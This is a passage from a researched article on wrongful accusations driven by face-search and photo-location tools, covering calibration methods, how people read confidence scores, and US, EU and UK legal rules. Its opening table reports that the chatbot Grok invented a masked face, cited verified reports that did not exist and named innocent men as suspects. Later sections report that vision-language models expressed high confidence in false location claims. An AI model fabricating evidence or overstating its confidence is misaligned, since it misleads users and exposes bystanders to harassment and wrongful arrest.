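People also accuse the wrong person without AI. After federal agents killed Alex Pretti in Minneapolis on 24 January 2026, social media users wrongly accused Evan Kilgore, a conservative commentator who was at home in Ohio, and circulated his real name and profile photograph (PolitiFact, 2026). Users also mistook a man with a Nazi tattoo for the officer involved in Good's death. Goldin (2026) traced the man's picture to a video from two days before the death. The pictures of both men were real, so anyone could have compared them and seen that their earlobes had different shapes.

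| Person wrongly accused | What people did | What AI did |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Grove and Steven Grove | Asked for an unmasked picture, shared it with the name and sent threats | Invented the covered part of a face |
| Michael Mallinson | Posted his name and photograph from a fake news account | Confirmed the claim and cited reports that did not exist |
| Hunter Kozak | Searched for his name | Identified him as the person the FBI wanted |
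| Evan Kilgore | Posted his name and photograph as the shooter's | Nothing reported |
| Man with the tattoo | Shared his picture as the officer's | Nothing reported |

### What was different in Boston

The best-known error of this kind by an online crowd happened in April 2013, long before chatbots could search the web. After two bombs exploded at the Boston Marathon, users of the discussion site Reddit searched photographs of the spectators for suspects. When the FBI released pictures of two men, some users thought that one looked like Sunil Tripathi, a student who had been missing for a month. People on Twitter then falsely claimed that police had named him over their radio. His family received many hostile messages. On 23 April, people from Brown University's rowing team spotted his body in the water in Providence, Rhode Island. He had played no part in the bombing. Reddit's general manager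 apologised to the family.

Haste, a chance resemblance and a non-existent official source all contributed to the 2013 accusation, so AI did not introduce any of these problems. The false claim about police radio and Grok's "verified reports" both made an accusation seem confirmed. The crowd in 2013 also found the family without a chatbot.

The pictures of the Boston suspects were genuine, so somebody who knew Tripathi could compare his photograph with the FBI's. In Minneapolis, Grok had invented the ICE officer's jaw, so neither a match nor a mismatch there would have proved anything. Reddit's moderators could also close a shared discussion, whereas Grok gave its wrong answers in separate replies, and its later correction did not reach everyone who had seen them. Reddit's users spent days sorting through pictures of the crowd, while the invented face of the ICE officer was circulating within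 hours of the shooting.

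## How a tool should state its confidence

Robert Dillon's "93% match" was a similarity score, while the 93.13 per cent on the Cybercheck report about Phillip Mendoza was a claimed accuracy. The police could not tell from either figure how likely the tool was to be right.

Dillon's score could have supported action only if somebody had run many searches like his, using blurred photographs of a screen and including searches for people who were not in the gallery. If 93 of every 100 top candidates with that score had been the right person, "93%" would have been a probability, though the other seven candidates would still have been bystanders.

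Cybercheck's figure should have been tested on cases in which investigators already knew where the suspect had been. A test on 2,900 such cases, about the number of location searches its founder mentioned in court, would have established the figure only to within about 0.9 percentage points either way. Establishing it to the second decimal place would have required about 25 million cases. If each of the 2,900 searches had been 93 per cent reliable, about 200 would be expected to be wrong, but the founder acknowledged only one error.

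### Measuring calibration

Suppose a tool gives 100 answers marked "90%" and 60 of them are right. Its stated confidence is 30 percentage points too high. To summarise such gaps across a whole test, testers often use the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the answers into groups with similar stated confidence, find the gap in each group, and average the gaps, giving more weight to larger groups:

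ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total. If the tool also gives 100 answers marked "60%", and 60 of those are right, the second group has no gap and the ECE is 0.15 (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0).

The Brier score looks at each answer separately. For a stated probability p and an outcome y, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, the formula is:

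Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

Lower scores are better. The 100 answers marked "90%" score 0.33, which is worse than the 0.25 the tool would get by marking every answer "50%".

A low ECE does not make a tool useful. If the tool marked all 100 answers "60%" and 60 were right, its ECE would be zero, but a user could not tell the good answers from the bad ones. Suppose it instead marked 50 answers "90%", of which 45 were right, and 50 answers "30%", of which 15 were right. The ECE would still be zero, but the Brier score would fall from 0.24 to 0.15, because the tool now separates answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely.

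Both measures are averages, so they can hide differences between groups of people, like those Geradts found. Testers also need a lot of data to check a high stated confidence. If a tool marks 100 answers "99%" and all of them are right, its true accuracy could still plausibly be 97 per cent, with three times as many errors as stated.

### Likelihood ratios need a base rate

A face-search tool usually does not know the base rate, but it can report a likelihood ratio, which the user can combine with the base rate using Bayes' rule:

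odds after the search = likelihood ratio × odds before the search

Suppose the likelihood ratio is 1,000 and the thief could be any of 100,000 adults in a city. The odds that a particular adult is the thief are 1 to 99,999 before the search and about 1 to 100 after it, a probability of about 1 per cent. If a till receipt had already narrowed the suspects to ten customers, the odds would be 1 to 9 before the search and 1,000 to 9 after it, a probability of about 99 per cent. A results page could show both calculations so that users see how much the probability depends on the other evidence.

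The base rate has to come from something other than the face search, or the investigator will count the same resemblance twice. For example, an investigator might reason that the search's top candidate is "probably" the thief, start from 50 per cent and apply the ratio of 1,000 to get 99.9 per cent.

The ratio is also reliable only if the developer calibrated it on pictures like those in the case. A ratio calibrated on passport-style portraits may be far too high for a blurred still, and a developer with no test results for such stills has no sound way to calculate one. The ratio depends on the comparison group too, so one based on random strangers would greatly overstate the evidence against a man whose brother is the other suspect.

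### A radius that contains the right place

For locations, conformal prediction can turn a tool's past errors into an error radius with a stated probability. The developer sets aside photographs whose true locations are on record and that played no part in training. The tool locates each one, and the developer sorts the errors from smallest to largest. For n photographs and an accepted failure rate α, the radius is the k-th smallest error, where:

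k = (1 − α) × (n + 1), rounded up

With 99 photographs and a 90 per cent target, k is 90, so the tool uses the 90th smallest error. If that error is 120 km, the tool draws a circle with a radius of 120 km around every new estimate. When a new photograph is of the same kind as the 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the original 99. This holds even if the errors don't follow a bell curve.

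Current models would need very large circles. In Zhang and Cheng's test on city panoramas, a 50 per cent circle for Gemini 2.5 Pro would have a radius of about 1 km, but an 80 per cent circle might need a radius of nearly 25 km, since only 81.7 per cent of the estimates were within 25 km. In Jin and colleagues' European test, 12.8 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors exceeded 100 km, so a 90 per cent circle would cover more than 31,000 square km. A vendor who prefers a smaller circle can choose a lower percentage, but should print that percentage beside the circle.

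The stated percentage holds for photographs on average but may be wrong for difficult ones. Amiri Shahbazi and Baheri (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Uncertainty Quantification via Conformal Prediction on Manifolds*, tested this on forecasts of the direction of the Earth's magnetic field. A region of fixed radius, meant to contain the true direction 90 per cent of the time, did so for 90.2 per cent of all forecasts but only 68.9 per cent of the hardest sixth. When they enlarged the radius for cases that looked difficult, coverage of the hardest sixth rose to 85.5 per cent. The same method could work for photographs if the tool can recognise the difficult ones.

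*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee including the right answer 90 per cent of the time for every kind of photograph. A system can also fall short of its target on average. *Spatially-Adaptive Conformal Graph Transformer for Indoor Localization in Wi-Fi Driven Networks* (2026) reports that a system for locating devices indoors aimed for 90 per cent and reached 84.8. The paper calls this very close, but the system missed 15.2 per cent of the time, about one and a half times the 10 per cent its target allows.

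The most serious failure occurs when new photographs differ from those the developer set aside for testing. *Where or Who?* found that 98 per cent of the test pictures in one widely used street-view collection came from people whose other pictures were in the training data. Software can then locate a picture partly by recognising the camera or the photographer's habits. When the researchers kept each photographer's pictures out of either the training data or the test, one specialised system's accuracy at naming the country fell from 73 to 47 per cent. Removing the same number of pictures at random made almost no difference. A radius based on the easier test would be much too small for pictures by someone who is not in the training data.

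A single circle is also a poor way to show a choice between distant places. If a beach could be in France or the Netherlands, a circle large enough for both would include much of Belgium. The system in *X Marks the Spot* (2026) can generate 16 possible locations for a photograph and group those within 200 km of each other. Two separate groups would show the user that the system's guesses are split between two areas. But the size of each group is not automatically a calibrated probability, so a developer would still have to check it against photographs whose locations are known.

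### Candidate lists that allow for a stranger

Conformal prediction can also set how many faces a search returns. Suppose a developer has 99 test photographs of people in the gallery and records the right person's similarity score for each. For a 90 per cent target, the cut-off is the tenth-lowest of those scores, and a new search returns everyone who scores at least that high. The list may contain one candidate for a clear photograph and 40 for a poor one, so its length shows how uncertain the search is.

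This calculation assumes that the person sought is in the gallery. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) show in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* that it can fail badly when that isn't true. If half of all searches are for people who aren't in the gallery, the list can contain the right person at most half the time, whatever percentage the developer promises.

One method adds a "joker" to the list, an entry that stands for anyone not in the labelled photographs. It leaves the joker out only when there is enough evidence that the person appears in those photographs. Part of that evidence comes from counting people who appear only once in them. If 300 of 2,000 photographs show such people, the chance that the next photograph shows somebody new is about 15 per cent. In tests on pictures of celebrities, lists with the joker met their 80 per cent target at every collection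 size, while ordinary lists fell short when the collection was small and many people were new.

The method assumes that the new photograph comes from the same source as the old ones. A count based on police custody photographs estimates how often the next person in custody will be new, but it is little help in estimating whether a thief on a doorbell camera will be. Xie and colleagues also note that the version with a firm mathematical guarantee did not perform best.

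Even a list that meets its target consists mostly of the wrong people. If it has ten names, at least nine are bystanders.

### "No reliable answer" as a result

A tool can also decline to answer when its confidence is too low. *Leveraging Selective Prediction for Reliable Image Geolocation* (2021) sets out the rule that the system returns a location only if its confidence passes a threshold. Testers then need to know what share of photographs the system answers and how often those answers are wrong. In the earlier example with 50 answers marked "90%" and 50 marked "30%", a tool that withheld the second group would answer half as often, but its accuracy would rise from 60 to 90 per cent.

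A tool's output format has to let it leave an answer blank or say "unknown". *GeoContext* found that models named no building in 43.6 per cent of responses when they could leave it blank, but in only 1.6 per cent when the format required a building and ruled out "unknown". A developer whose web page has a compulsory address field may therefore get an address for almost every photograph, however little it shows.

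Face search software usually abstains when no match reaches a minimum similarity score, but a score that works for good photographs can fail for bad ones. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, set a threshold of 0.495 using clear police photographs. With those photographs, it accepted about 99 per cent or more of the people in the gallery. With faces reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, it accepted less than 2 per cent, so the software would nearly always return nobody.

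The best threshold ranged from 0.296 to 0.519, depending mostly on image quality. A police force could not choose a separate threshold for each condition. Even when the researchers did so, the software accepted about 28 to 38 per cent of the lowest-quality images of people who were absent.

They then ran ten separately trained versions of the software and accepted a candidate only if all ten ranked the same person first. With the worst images, this method wrongly accepted fewer than 3 per cent of absent people. It found only 28 to 46 per cent of those present, but when it accepted one of them, it gave the right identity at least 97 per cent of the time.

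Agreement was a less reliable sign with clear photographs, perhaps because all ten versions could match them to the same lookalike. They agreed on a wrong person in about 6 to 8 per cent of searches for people who were not in the gallery. If only one search in ten were for somebody in the gallery, about a third of the unanimous results would be wrong. The ten versions shared one design and one set of training pictures, and the gallery held only about 13,000 people, all of them black men. A gallery of millions would contain many more lookalikes on which they could agree.

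### Confidence figures from chatbots

Researchers often get a confidence score from a chatbot by asking for one. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025), a study of vision-language models, instructs the model to work through a problem and then write an answer and a confidence score, giving "80%" as an example. The model generates that score the same way as the rest of its text, so researchers can only tell whether the score is meaningful by checking the model's answers against the correct ones.

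*GeoContext* compares models' stated confidence with their accuracy in identifying locations. In September 2026 its researchers showed five models street pictures and asked them whether each was taken within 150 metres of a named place, and how confident they were on a scale from 0 to 1. Overall, the models accepted 37.7 per cent of the false claims, and they gave 83.8 per cent of those wrong answers a confidence of at least 0.8.

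| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of false acceptances with confidence of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | 97.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | 99.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 65.0% |

If half the claims put to Gemini were true, about 73 per cent of its acceptances would be right (0.935 / (0.935 + 0.351)). Yet its median confidence in the false claims it accepted was 0.95. A user could filter out most of Claude Opus 5's false acceptances by ignoring those with a confidence below 0.8, but this would do almost nothing for Gemini or the two Qwen models. But Claude was so cautious that it also rejected more than half of the true claims. All five models had trouble with false claims that were only 150 to 300 metres off, an error that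 can send somebody to the wrong street.

Confidence figures may be poor partly because a model can write fluently about a picture even when its reading of the picture is uncertain. *VL-Calibration* (2026) therefore trains models to give two figures, one for what they see in the picture and one for their reasoning. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested an ordinary model and one trained this way by changing parts of their written reasoning. The ordinary model's confidence in what it had seen barely changed in roughly two-thirds of cases, and the trained model's barely changed in 70 to 79 per cent. A model's average confidence can therefore become more accurate while the figure for a particular photograph still has little to do with the reasons printed beside it.

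A confidence figure can also mix up how likely an answer is to be right with how specific it is. *Not Where You Think* (2026), a paper on protecting location privacy, includes instructions for a model to give 0.90 or more for a specific place with a visible sign, 0.70 to 0.89 for the right city and probably the right neighbourhood, and 0.20 to 0.44 when it can name only a country or large region. If a model could identify the country in a photograph as Portugal with certainty, but not the region or city, it would have to give a low figure. A user would probably read 0.3 as a 30 per cent chance of being right. Writing "Portugal: 99%; Lisbon: 30%" would be clearer, if tests supported both numbers.

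### How people read scores and labels

Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, showed 149 people a real surveillance camera picture of a robber and three presumably innocent lookalikes. The researchers randomly assigned the three faces scores of 98, 90 and 84. Higher scores made the faces look more like the robber to participants, whose average ratings on a seven-point scale of resemblance were 4.2 for the face marked 98, 3.6 for the one marked 90 and 3.2 for the one marked 84.

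The men's scores did not affect whom participants accused, and each score attracted about a third of the choices. Most participants also did badly on questions about what they had been shown, so some may have paid little attention to the scores. About three-quarters of participants picked one of the three men, although they could have answered "none of them". Because everybody saw scores, the experiment cannot show whether seeing a score makes people more likely to pick somebody. In a second task, participants most often picked the man whose file mentioned similar past crimes, a detail the researchers had also assigned at random.

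Other experiments show people trusting face recognition too little. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, participants saw computer scores that were always correct and were told the system was extremely accurate. The scores helped, but participants still made mistakes they could have avoided by following the scores. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes earlier work in which people assisted by a simulated system did worse than the system alone, because they overturned its correct results and missed its errors. These tests mostly involved deciding whether two pictures showed the same person. Following the software is a good strategy for that task, but a poor one when searching a large gallery that may not include the person sought.

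Stating a system's overall accuracy may not help people tell when to trust it. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, participants matched faces about equally well whether the researchers described the system's accuracy as high, low or unknown. Participants told it was high tended to accept more of the system's wrong answers, and those told it was low tended to reject more of its right ones, but these differences were not statistically significant.

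Words can influence people too. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* cites an experiment by Fysh and Bindemann in which labelling pairs of faces "same", "different" or "unresolved" affected how accurately people matched them. Readers can also interpret vaguer terms differently. One officer may take "likely match" to mean 55 per cent and another 95. Developers who use such terms should state the range each one stands for and test that range like any other figure.

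### If users ignore the caveats

Better figures may achieve little, because people skip the small print. In Dillon's case, a written policy did not keep the 93 per cent figure out of the warrant application. A warning on every result also doesn't help the user tell a good result from a bad one. A message that appears only when the photograph is worse than any the developer has tested would be more useful, because it is about that particular photograph.

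Even after a warning, the user needs something better to rely on. *GeoContext* found that models repeated a user's hint about a location less often when warned that it might be wrong. Their accuracy rose by about four percentage points at places they could usually recognise without help, but did not improve significantly elsewhere. People may respond differently, but an officer with one blurred still and no other evidence is in a similar position to a model that cannot recognise the place.

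Another option is to hide the score until the examiner has compared the faces and recorded a judgement. The software can still use it to decide whether to return anybody. Stewart and Kukucka describe a fingerprint experiment in which examiners more often declared a match with whichever print was listed first, even though the researchers had shuffled the order. Some examiners have therefore called for systems to remove scores and shuffle candidates. This should make comparisons fairer, but hiding scores might not prevent many false accusations, since random scores did not affect whom Stewart and Kukucka's participants picked.

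Showing several candidates makes clear that the software has not narrowed the match to one person. It does not stop people from choosing one, as the same experiment shows, and it exposes more bystanders to suspicion.

The most demanding design would require corroboration before the investigator sees a name. The software would show the investigator faces labelled only with code numbers. A second officer would receive the names, without the scores or the first officer's opinion, and check phone, work or payment records for a link to the crime. The investigator would learn a candidate's name only if the second officer found such a link. In Dillon's case, police would have had to account for the number-plate search and the 300 miles to his home before drafting a warrant.

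None of these experiments tested that design, but *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* supports keeping the two officers apart. Participants' decisions shifted towards the verdict of a fictional "super-recogniser", someone exceptionally good at recognising faces, and their own skill at recognising faces did not protect them. The system would also have to reject photo lineups as corroboration, because they depend on the same resemblance as the search.

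Some correct leads would stall because the culprit left no records that an officer could check. The design also requires a second officer. A householder searching at home works alone, and a face-search website cannot easily check whether a receipt she uploads is genuine.

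## Accuracy standards and legal duties

No US federal law sets a minimum accuracy for the face-search or location tools that police use, and the federal government's AI framework does not set one either. The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026) points out that the framework has no general rules for reverse searches, such as geofence warrants, in which police start with a crime and look for a suspect. Existing duties come from state laws, court settlements, consumer law and police forces' own policies, and some of these would have done little to help the people wrongly accused so far.

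### Tested accuracy and usable pictures

Virginia has one of the few laws that set a numerical accuracy standard. Police there may use only face recognition software that has achieved a true positive rate of at least 98 per cent in a NIST test, with minimal variation between demographic groups. Police departments in Kentucky can adopt the Kentucky League of Cities' model policy, *Facial Recognition* (2025). It requires a "minimum accuracy standard" for all demographic groups, with reference to NIST's tests, but gives no figure.

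A true-positive rate covers only searches for people who are in the gallery. To protect bystanders, a standard would also have to cap the false-alarm rate. That rate would have to be measured on a gallery as large as the one the police search, and for the group with the most errors.

A testing duty would have helped most with Cybercheck, if it had applied before police paid for the reports.

How accurate a tool needs to be depends on what its users do with the answer. Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026) compares policing with medicine, where tests for infections often accept more false alarms to avoid missing contagious people. Doctors then examine the patients, under professional standards and regulatory oversight. A simple rule for such trade-offs is to act only if the probability p that the answer is right satisfies:

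p > H / (H + B)

Acting on a match does more good than harm on average only if p, the probability that the match is correct, exceeds H/(H + B), where H is the harm of acting against the wrong person and B is the benefit of acting against the right one. If a wrongful arrest does ten times as much harm as a correct arrest does good, p must exceed 91 per cent (10/11). If the next step is checking number-plate records, and H is a tenth of B, p need only exceed 9 per cent (0.1/1.1). The same match can therefore justify checking records but not making an arrest. The legal standard for an arrest is lower than 91 per cent. US courts have refused to express probable cause as a percentage, and officers don't have to show that a suspect is more likely guilty than not.

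Rules on image quality are vaguer. Kentucky's model policy notes that image quality may affect reliability but sets no minimum for searches. Robert Dillon's lawyers believe police used photographs of a screen, which a rule requiring the original video frame and a minimum face size would have excluded.

The rule should also cover AI-enhanced pictures. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes a Washington state case, Puloka, in which prosecutors persuaded a court to exclude AI-enhanced video that the defence wanted to use. It would be odd to let police use the same kind of picture to choose a suspect.

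### Two reviewers

Under the EU's AI Act, nobody may act on a match from remote biometric identification until at least two people with the necessary training and authority have separately confirmed it. Remote biometric identification means identifying people, typically at a distance, without their active involvement. EU or national law can exempt police and border agencies where lawmakers consider the requirement disproportionate.

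A second reviewer helps only if the two people make different mistakes. The untrained volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' study wrongly accepted 21 per cent of the lookalike pairs that would pass a strict threshold. Two such people would both accept 4.4 per cent of these pairs (0.21²) if their errors were independent, but still 21 per cent if they made the same errors.

Kentucky's model policy also requires two examiners, but the first sends the second only the pairs that look like a match, so the second knows what the first concluded. Mixing in some rejected pairs would hide the first examiner's conclusion.

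A second reviewer might have helped Angela Lipps, who alleges that the woman on the bank video had a different build and tattoos. Training can also affect who is liable for a mistake. The city of Reno's liability for Jason Killinger's arrest depends on how it trained its officers, according to Burt (2026) in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

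In October 2018 somebody stole several watches from a shop in Detroit. A face search using a still from the shop's video produced an old driving licence photograph of Robert Williams. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked him from a photo lineup. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 outside his home, in front of his wife and young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours.

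The city settled his lawsuit in June 2024. It paid $300,000 and accepted these rules, which a federal court can enforce for four years:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face search, or because of a lineup that directly follows one.
- They may not put somebody in a lineup because of a face match alone. They need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime.
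- Officers must have training in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour.
- The department must audit cases since 2017 in which it used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

The second rule would have stopped the lineups that helped put Dillon and Jalil Richardson in jail, unless police had first found other evidence. Kentucky's model policy also requires corroboration, but it would not have stopped them because its examples of corroboration include "eyewitness identification procedures" alongside fingerprints. An officer could follow the policy and still rely on a witness who picked a lookalike.

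It is hard to tell how well the Detroit rules have worked. The city's best-known wrongful arrests, of Robert Williams, Michael Oliver and Porcha Woodruff, all happened before the settlement. If no newer cases were known, that would not prove much yet, because Kimberlee Williams's arrest in Maryland took 58 months to become public.

Woodruff's case shows why the lineup rule matters. Police arrested her for a carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. They had run a facial recognition search on petrol station video, and the victim had picked her photograph from a lineup. A federal judge ruled against her in August 2025, and her lawyer planned to appeal, according to an Associated Press report published by Michigan Public (2025). A law that forbids arrests based on a face match alone does not clearly protect someone a witness has also picked from a lineup.

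### The arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio

A Kentucky judge has ruled on an arrest allegedly based only on a face-search match. According to *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026), a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, on 30 August 2024, apparently using a fake Texas driving licence. The teller refused and he left. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a face search on a still from the bank's camera and got two candidates: an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and a different man's Facebook profile.

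At most one of the two could be the culprit, so even if one of them certainly was, and nothing else favoured either, the chance that it was Osorio was only 50 per cent. The lawsuit does not explain why Kilmer chose Osorio. It alleges that Kilmer ignored obvious differences in hair, head shape and features, and did nothing further to confirm the match.

The department's policy treated face matches only as leads. Kilmer nevertheless applied for a warrant. He wrote that he had used "investigatory tools" to identify the suspect and did not mention the face search. Police arrested Osorio in Florida and sent him to Kentucky, where a grand jury indicted him for forgery. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he proved that he had been at work in Nebraska at the time.

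Reports differ on when police arrested Osorio. ID Tech gives the year as 2024, but that is probably when the attempted fraud took place. According to the more detailed timeline, police arrested Osorio on 9 January 2025, Osorio was released on bond on 24 January, and the case ended on 7 May.

Osorio sued in January 2026 for false arrest and malicious prosecution (*Osorio v. Kilmer*, No. 2:26-cv-00004, Eastern District of Kentucky). Kilmer denied wrongdoing and asked the court to dismiss the case. He claimed qualified immunity, which shields US officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

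Judge S. Chad Meredith refused in early November 2026. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and he compared an unverified match to shaking a Magic 8 Ball, a fortune-telling toy. He also saw "good reason" to believe that nobody would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had explained how he identified Osorio.

The ruling is narrow. At this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, so nobody has yet proved that Kilmer did no other work on the case. Other courts do not have to follow a district judge's ruling. Police can still run face searches, and the ruling does not settle how much corroboration is enough. An officer who also used a lineup could argue that it corroborated the match.

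The case also shows how little a policy can do by itself. Kentucky League of Cities (2024), an earlier version of the model policy, already called for a second examiner, a background check on the candidate and further investigation. The current version states that it creates no higher duty of care in civil claims and that breaking it can lead only to internal discipline or criminal charges. A person arrested in breach of such a policy therefore needs another legal basis for a claim, as Osorio found in the Constitution.

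Florence's police had attracted criticism before Osorio sued. The AI Incident Database's *Florence Kentucky Police Department* links the force to a January 2025 entry about agencies that allegedly bypassed investigative standards.

### What judges and defendants learn

Police in Cleveland, Ohio, also left a face search out of a warrant application. After somebody shot and killed Blake Story in February 2024, officers watching street cameras noticed a man who looked like the gunman and had gone into a nearby shop. A detective later testified that the two had the same "build, hair style, clothing and walking characteristics", according to Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*. The ACLU of Ohio reports that police sent the shop's video to a state intelligence group, whose Clearview face search led them to Qeyeon Tolbert. Police then got a warrant to search his home.

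The case against Tolbert depended on identifying the man in the shop as both the gunman and Tolbert. Clearview could help only with identifying him as Tolbert, so even a perfect face match would not have shown that Tolbert fired the gun. The judge who approved the warrant did not know that software had supplied the name.

A trial judge later suppressed the evidence from the search, so prosecutors can't use it at trial. Prosecutors appealed (*State v. Tolbert*, No. CA-25-114748). In the ACLU's *Amicus Curiae Brief*, civil liberties groups and defence lawyers urged the appeals court to uphold the order, arguing that the detective's false statements in the application were intentional or reckless.

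The outcome of the appeal is unclear. Hoodline's *Cleveland cops go all in on face scans* (2026) reports that in June 2026 defence lawyers and campaigners still hoped the trial judge's ruling would force police to disclose more. Unlike Osorio, Tolbert has not been shown to be innocent, and suppressing the evidence could let a guilty man go free. That risk is one reason to require disclosure before the search, when a judge can still ask for more evidence.

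Under a duty to disclose, the application in Dillon's case would have had to mention the quality of the pictures and the number-plate search that found no sign of his vehicles. But the judge also has to read the application carefully. *Unwarranted Warrants* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025), a study of warrant reviews in Utah, found that the median review took three minutes and that judges eventually approved 98 per cent of applications. A short, standard form that lists the gallery, the threshold, the other candidates and any evidence against the match would suit a three-minute review better than a long technical report.

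Defendants need the same information, and some never learn that a search took place. Criminal Legal News describes how a case can rest on evidence police found later, such as a car or a confession, with no mention in the file of the software that first picked out the suspect. Washington and Maryland require disclosure to defendants. This would have helped Willie Allen Lynch, who never got enough information about the search in his case to challenge it.

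Prosecutors can also lose a case because of secrecy. Internet Cases' *Facial recognition missteps lead to dismissal in New York criminal case* describes a harassment case in which investigators relied on a search by New York's fire department instead of the police's approved methods. The search used Clearview without authorisation, and the lineup included a digitally altered photograph. The defendant argued that prosecutors had failed to hand over evidence about the search, and the court dismissed the case.

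### Records and audits

An audit after a wrongful arrest may prevent another. Prosecutors dropped the charge against Dillon in October 2024. If the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had then examined how its 93 per cent match went wrong, it could have changed its practice before it searched for Richardson's face in 2025.

Kentucky's model policy requires departments to record every search, keep the images and carry out yearly audits of whether officers followed the policy. The audits would be more useful if they also tracked each match to the end of the case, counting arrests, dropped charges and proven mistakes. These figures would supply most of what is missing from current counts of wrongful arrests.

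### How state, EU and British rules compare

US states have chosen quite different points at which to control police face search:

| Place | Main limit on police | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Software must reach 98% true positives in a NIST test | False alarms when the person sought is not in the gallery |
| Maryland | Only for certain crimes, and a match needs independent evidence to support probable cause | Whether judges check that the evidence is really independent |
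| Montana | A warrant before most searches | A wrong match from a lawful search |
| Vermont | A ban on nearly all police use | Searches by shops and private individuals |
| European Union | Confirmation by two people | National exemptions for police |
| United Kingdom | General law and police policy | No fixed accuracy or review standard |

More states may follow. ID Tech reports that a New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

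The EU's two-person rule was due to apply from August 2026, but EU legislators agreed in May 2026 to postpone it to 2 December 2027. Since February 2025, the Act has banned building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the web or security cameras. It has also allowed police to use live face recognition in public only for a few serious purposes, such as finding a missing person or stopping a terrorist attack. When the postponed rules take effect, police will also be barred from making a decision that has a harmful legal effect on someone based solely on a search of recorded images.

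British police have so far relied on general law, including data protection, human rights and equality law. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live face recognition unlawfully. Officers had too much discretion over where to use it and whom to look for, and the force had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased. Equality law can therefore require police to test software for bias, although the court did not set a standard that the software must meet. To arrest someone, officers need reasonable grounds to suspect them and to believe that the arrest is necessary.

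The Home Office began consulting on a dedicated legal framework in December 2025, and police use of face recognition has kept growing. *A federal judge in Kentucky denied immunity…* (2026), a surveillance newsletter from Crow's Nest, lists two developments from November 2026: Merseyside Police's plan to use live face recognition in Liverpool with Home Office money, and a trial in which 100 Metropolitan Police officers search faces with their phones.

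### Banks, data brokers and shops

Police rules do not cover a search that a company runs. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator wrote to police in Montgomery County, Maryland, in March 2020. The investigator said that an alert from Crimedex, a service for sharing information about crimes, had "suggested, using facial recognition software," that Williams was the suspect. The investigator compared her arrest photographs with the bank's stills and concluded that they showed the same woman, according to a letter from the ACLU (2026). Police could close this gap by applying their corroboration rule to every face match, whoever made it.

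The main US accuracy duty for data brokers comes from the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". People can dispute an entry, and the company usually has 30 days to investigate. An employer who rejects someone because of a report has to tell that person which company supplied it. These rules would help someone who lost a flat because of a debt owed by another person with the same name, but they often don't cover the people-search sites and address files that lead strangers or police to the wrong address.

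A 2021 Supreme Court case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, shows that people may be unable to recover damages even where the Act applies. The credit bureau TransUnion had compared only customers' first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car in his own name because of a false match. A class of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files sued, but the court let only 1,853 of them recover damages for the alerts, because TransUnion had sent only those people's reports to other businesses.

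In December 2024, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed to bring many more data brokers under the Act, including sellers of the names and addresses in credit files, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025. In California, registered brokers have had to act since August 2026 on deletion requests that residents make through a single state website. This is much easier than writing to every broker, but public records are exempt. The website also would not help the invented family on Oak Street, because their address is on somebody else's profile.

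The Rite Aid case is a warning to shops in the United States. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, alleged that the pharmacy chain had failed to test the accuracy of its face recognition system, had used poor-quality pictures and had not trained staff properly. Because of false alerts, employees followed and searched customers, called the police on some, and in one case stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

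The settlement barred Rite Aid for five years from using face recognition for security. If the company uses such a system afterwards, it must test the system, tell customers about it and investigate their complaints. The order binds only Rite Aid, but the commission based its case on a general ban on unfair business practices, so it could make similar claims against other shops.

### Regulation or prohibition

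Some people think face search would be acceptable if the software were tested and the requirement to corroborate matches were enforced. Others want police to stop using it. They argue that officers ignore rules that allow a match to be used only as a lead, and that more accurate software will increase surveillance.

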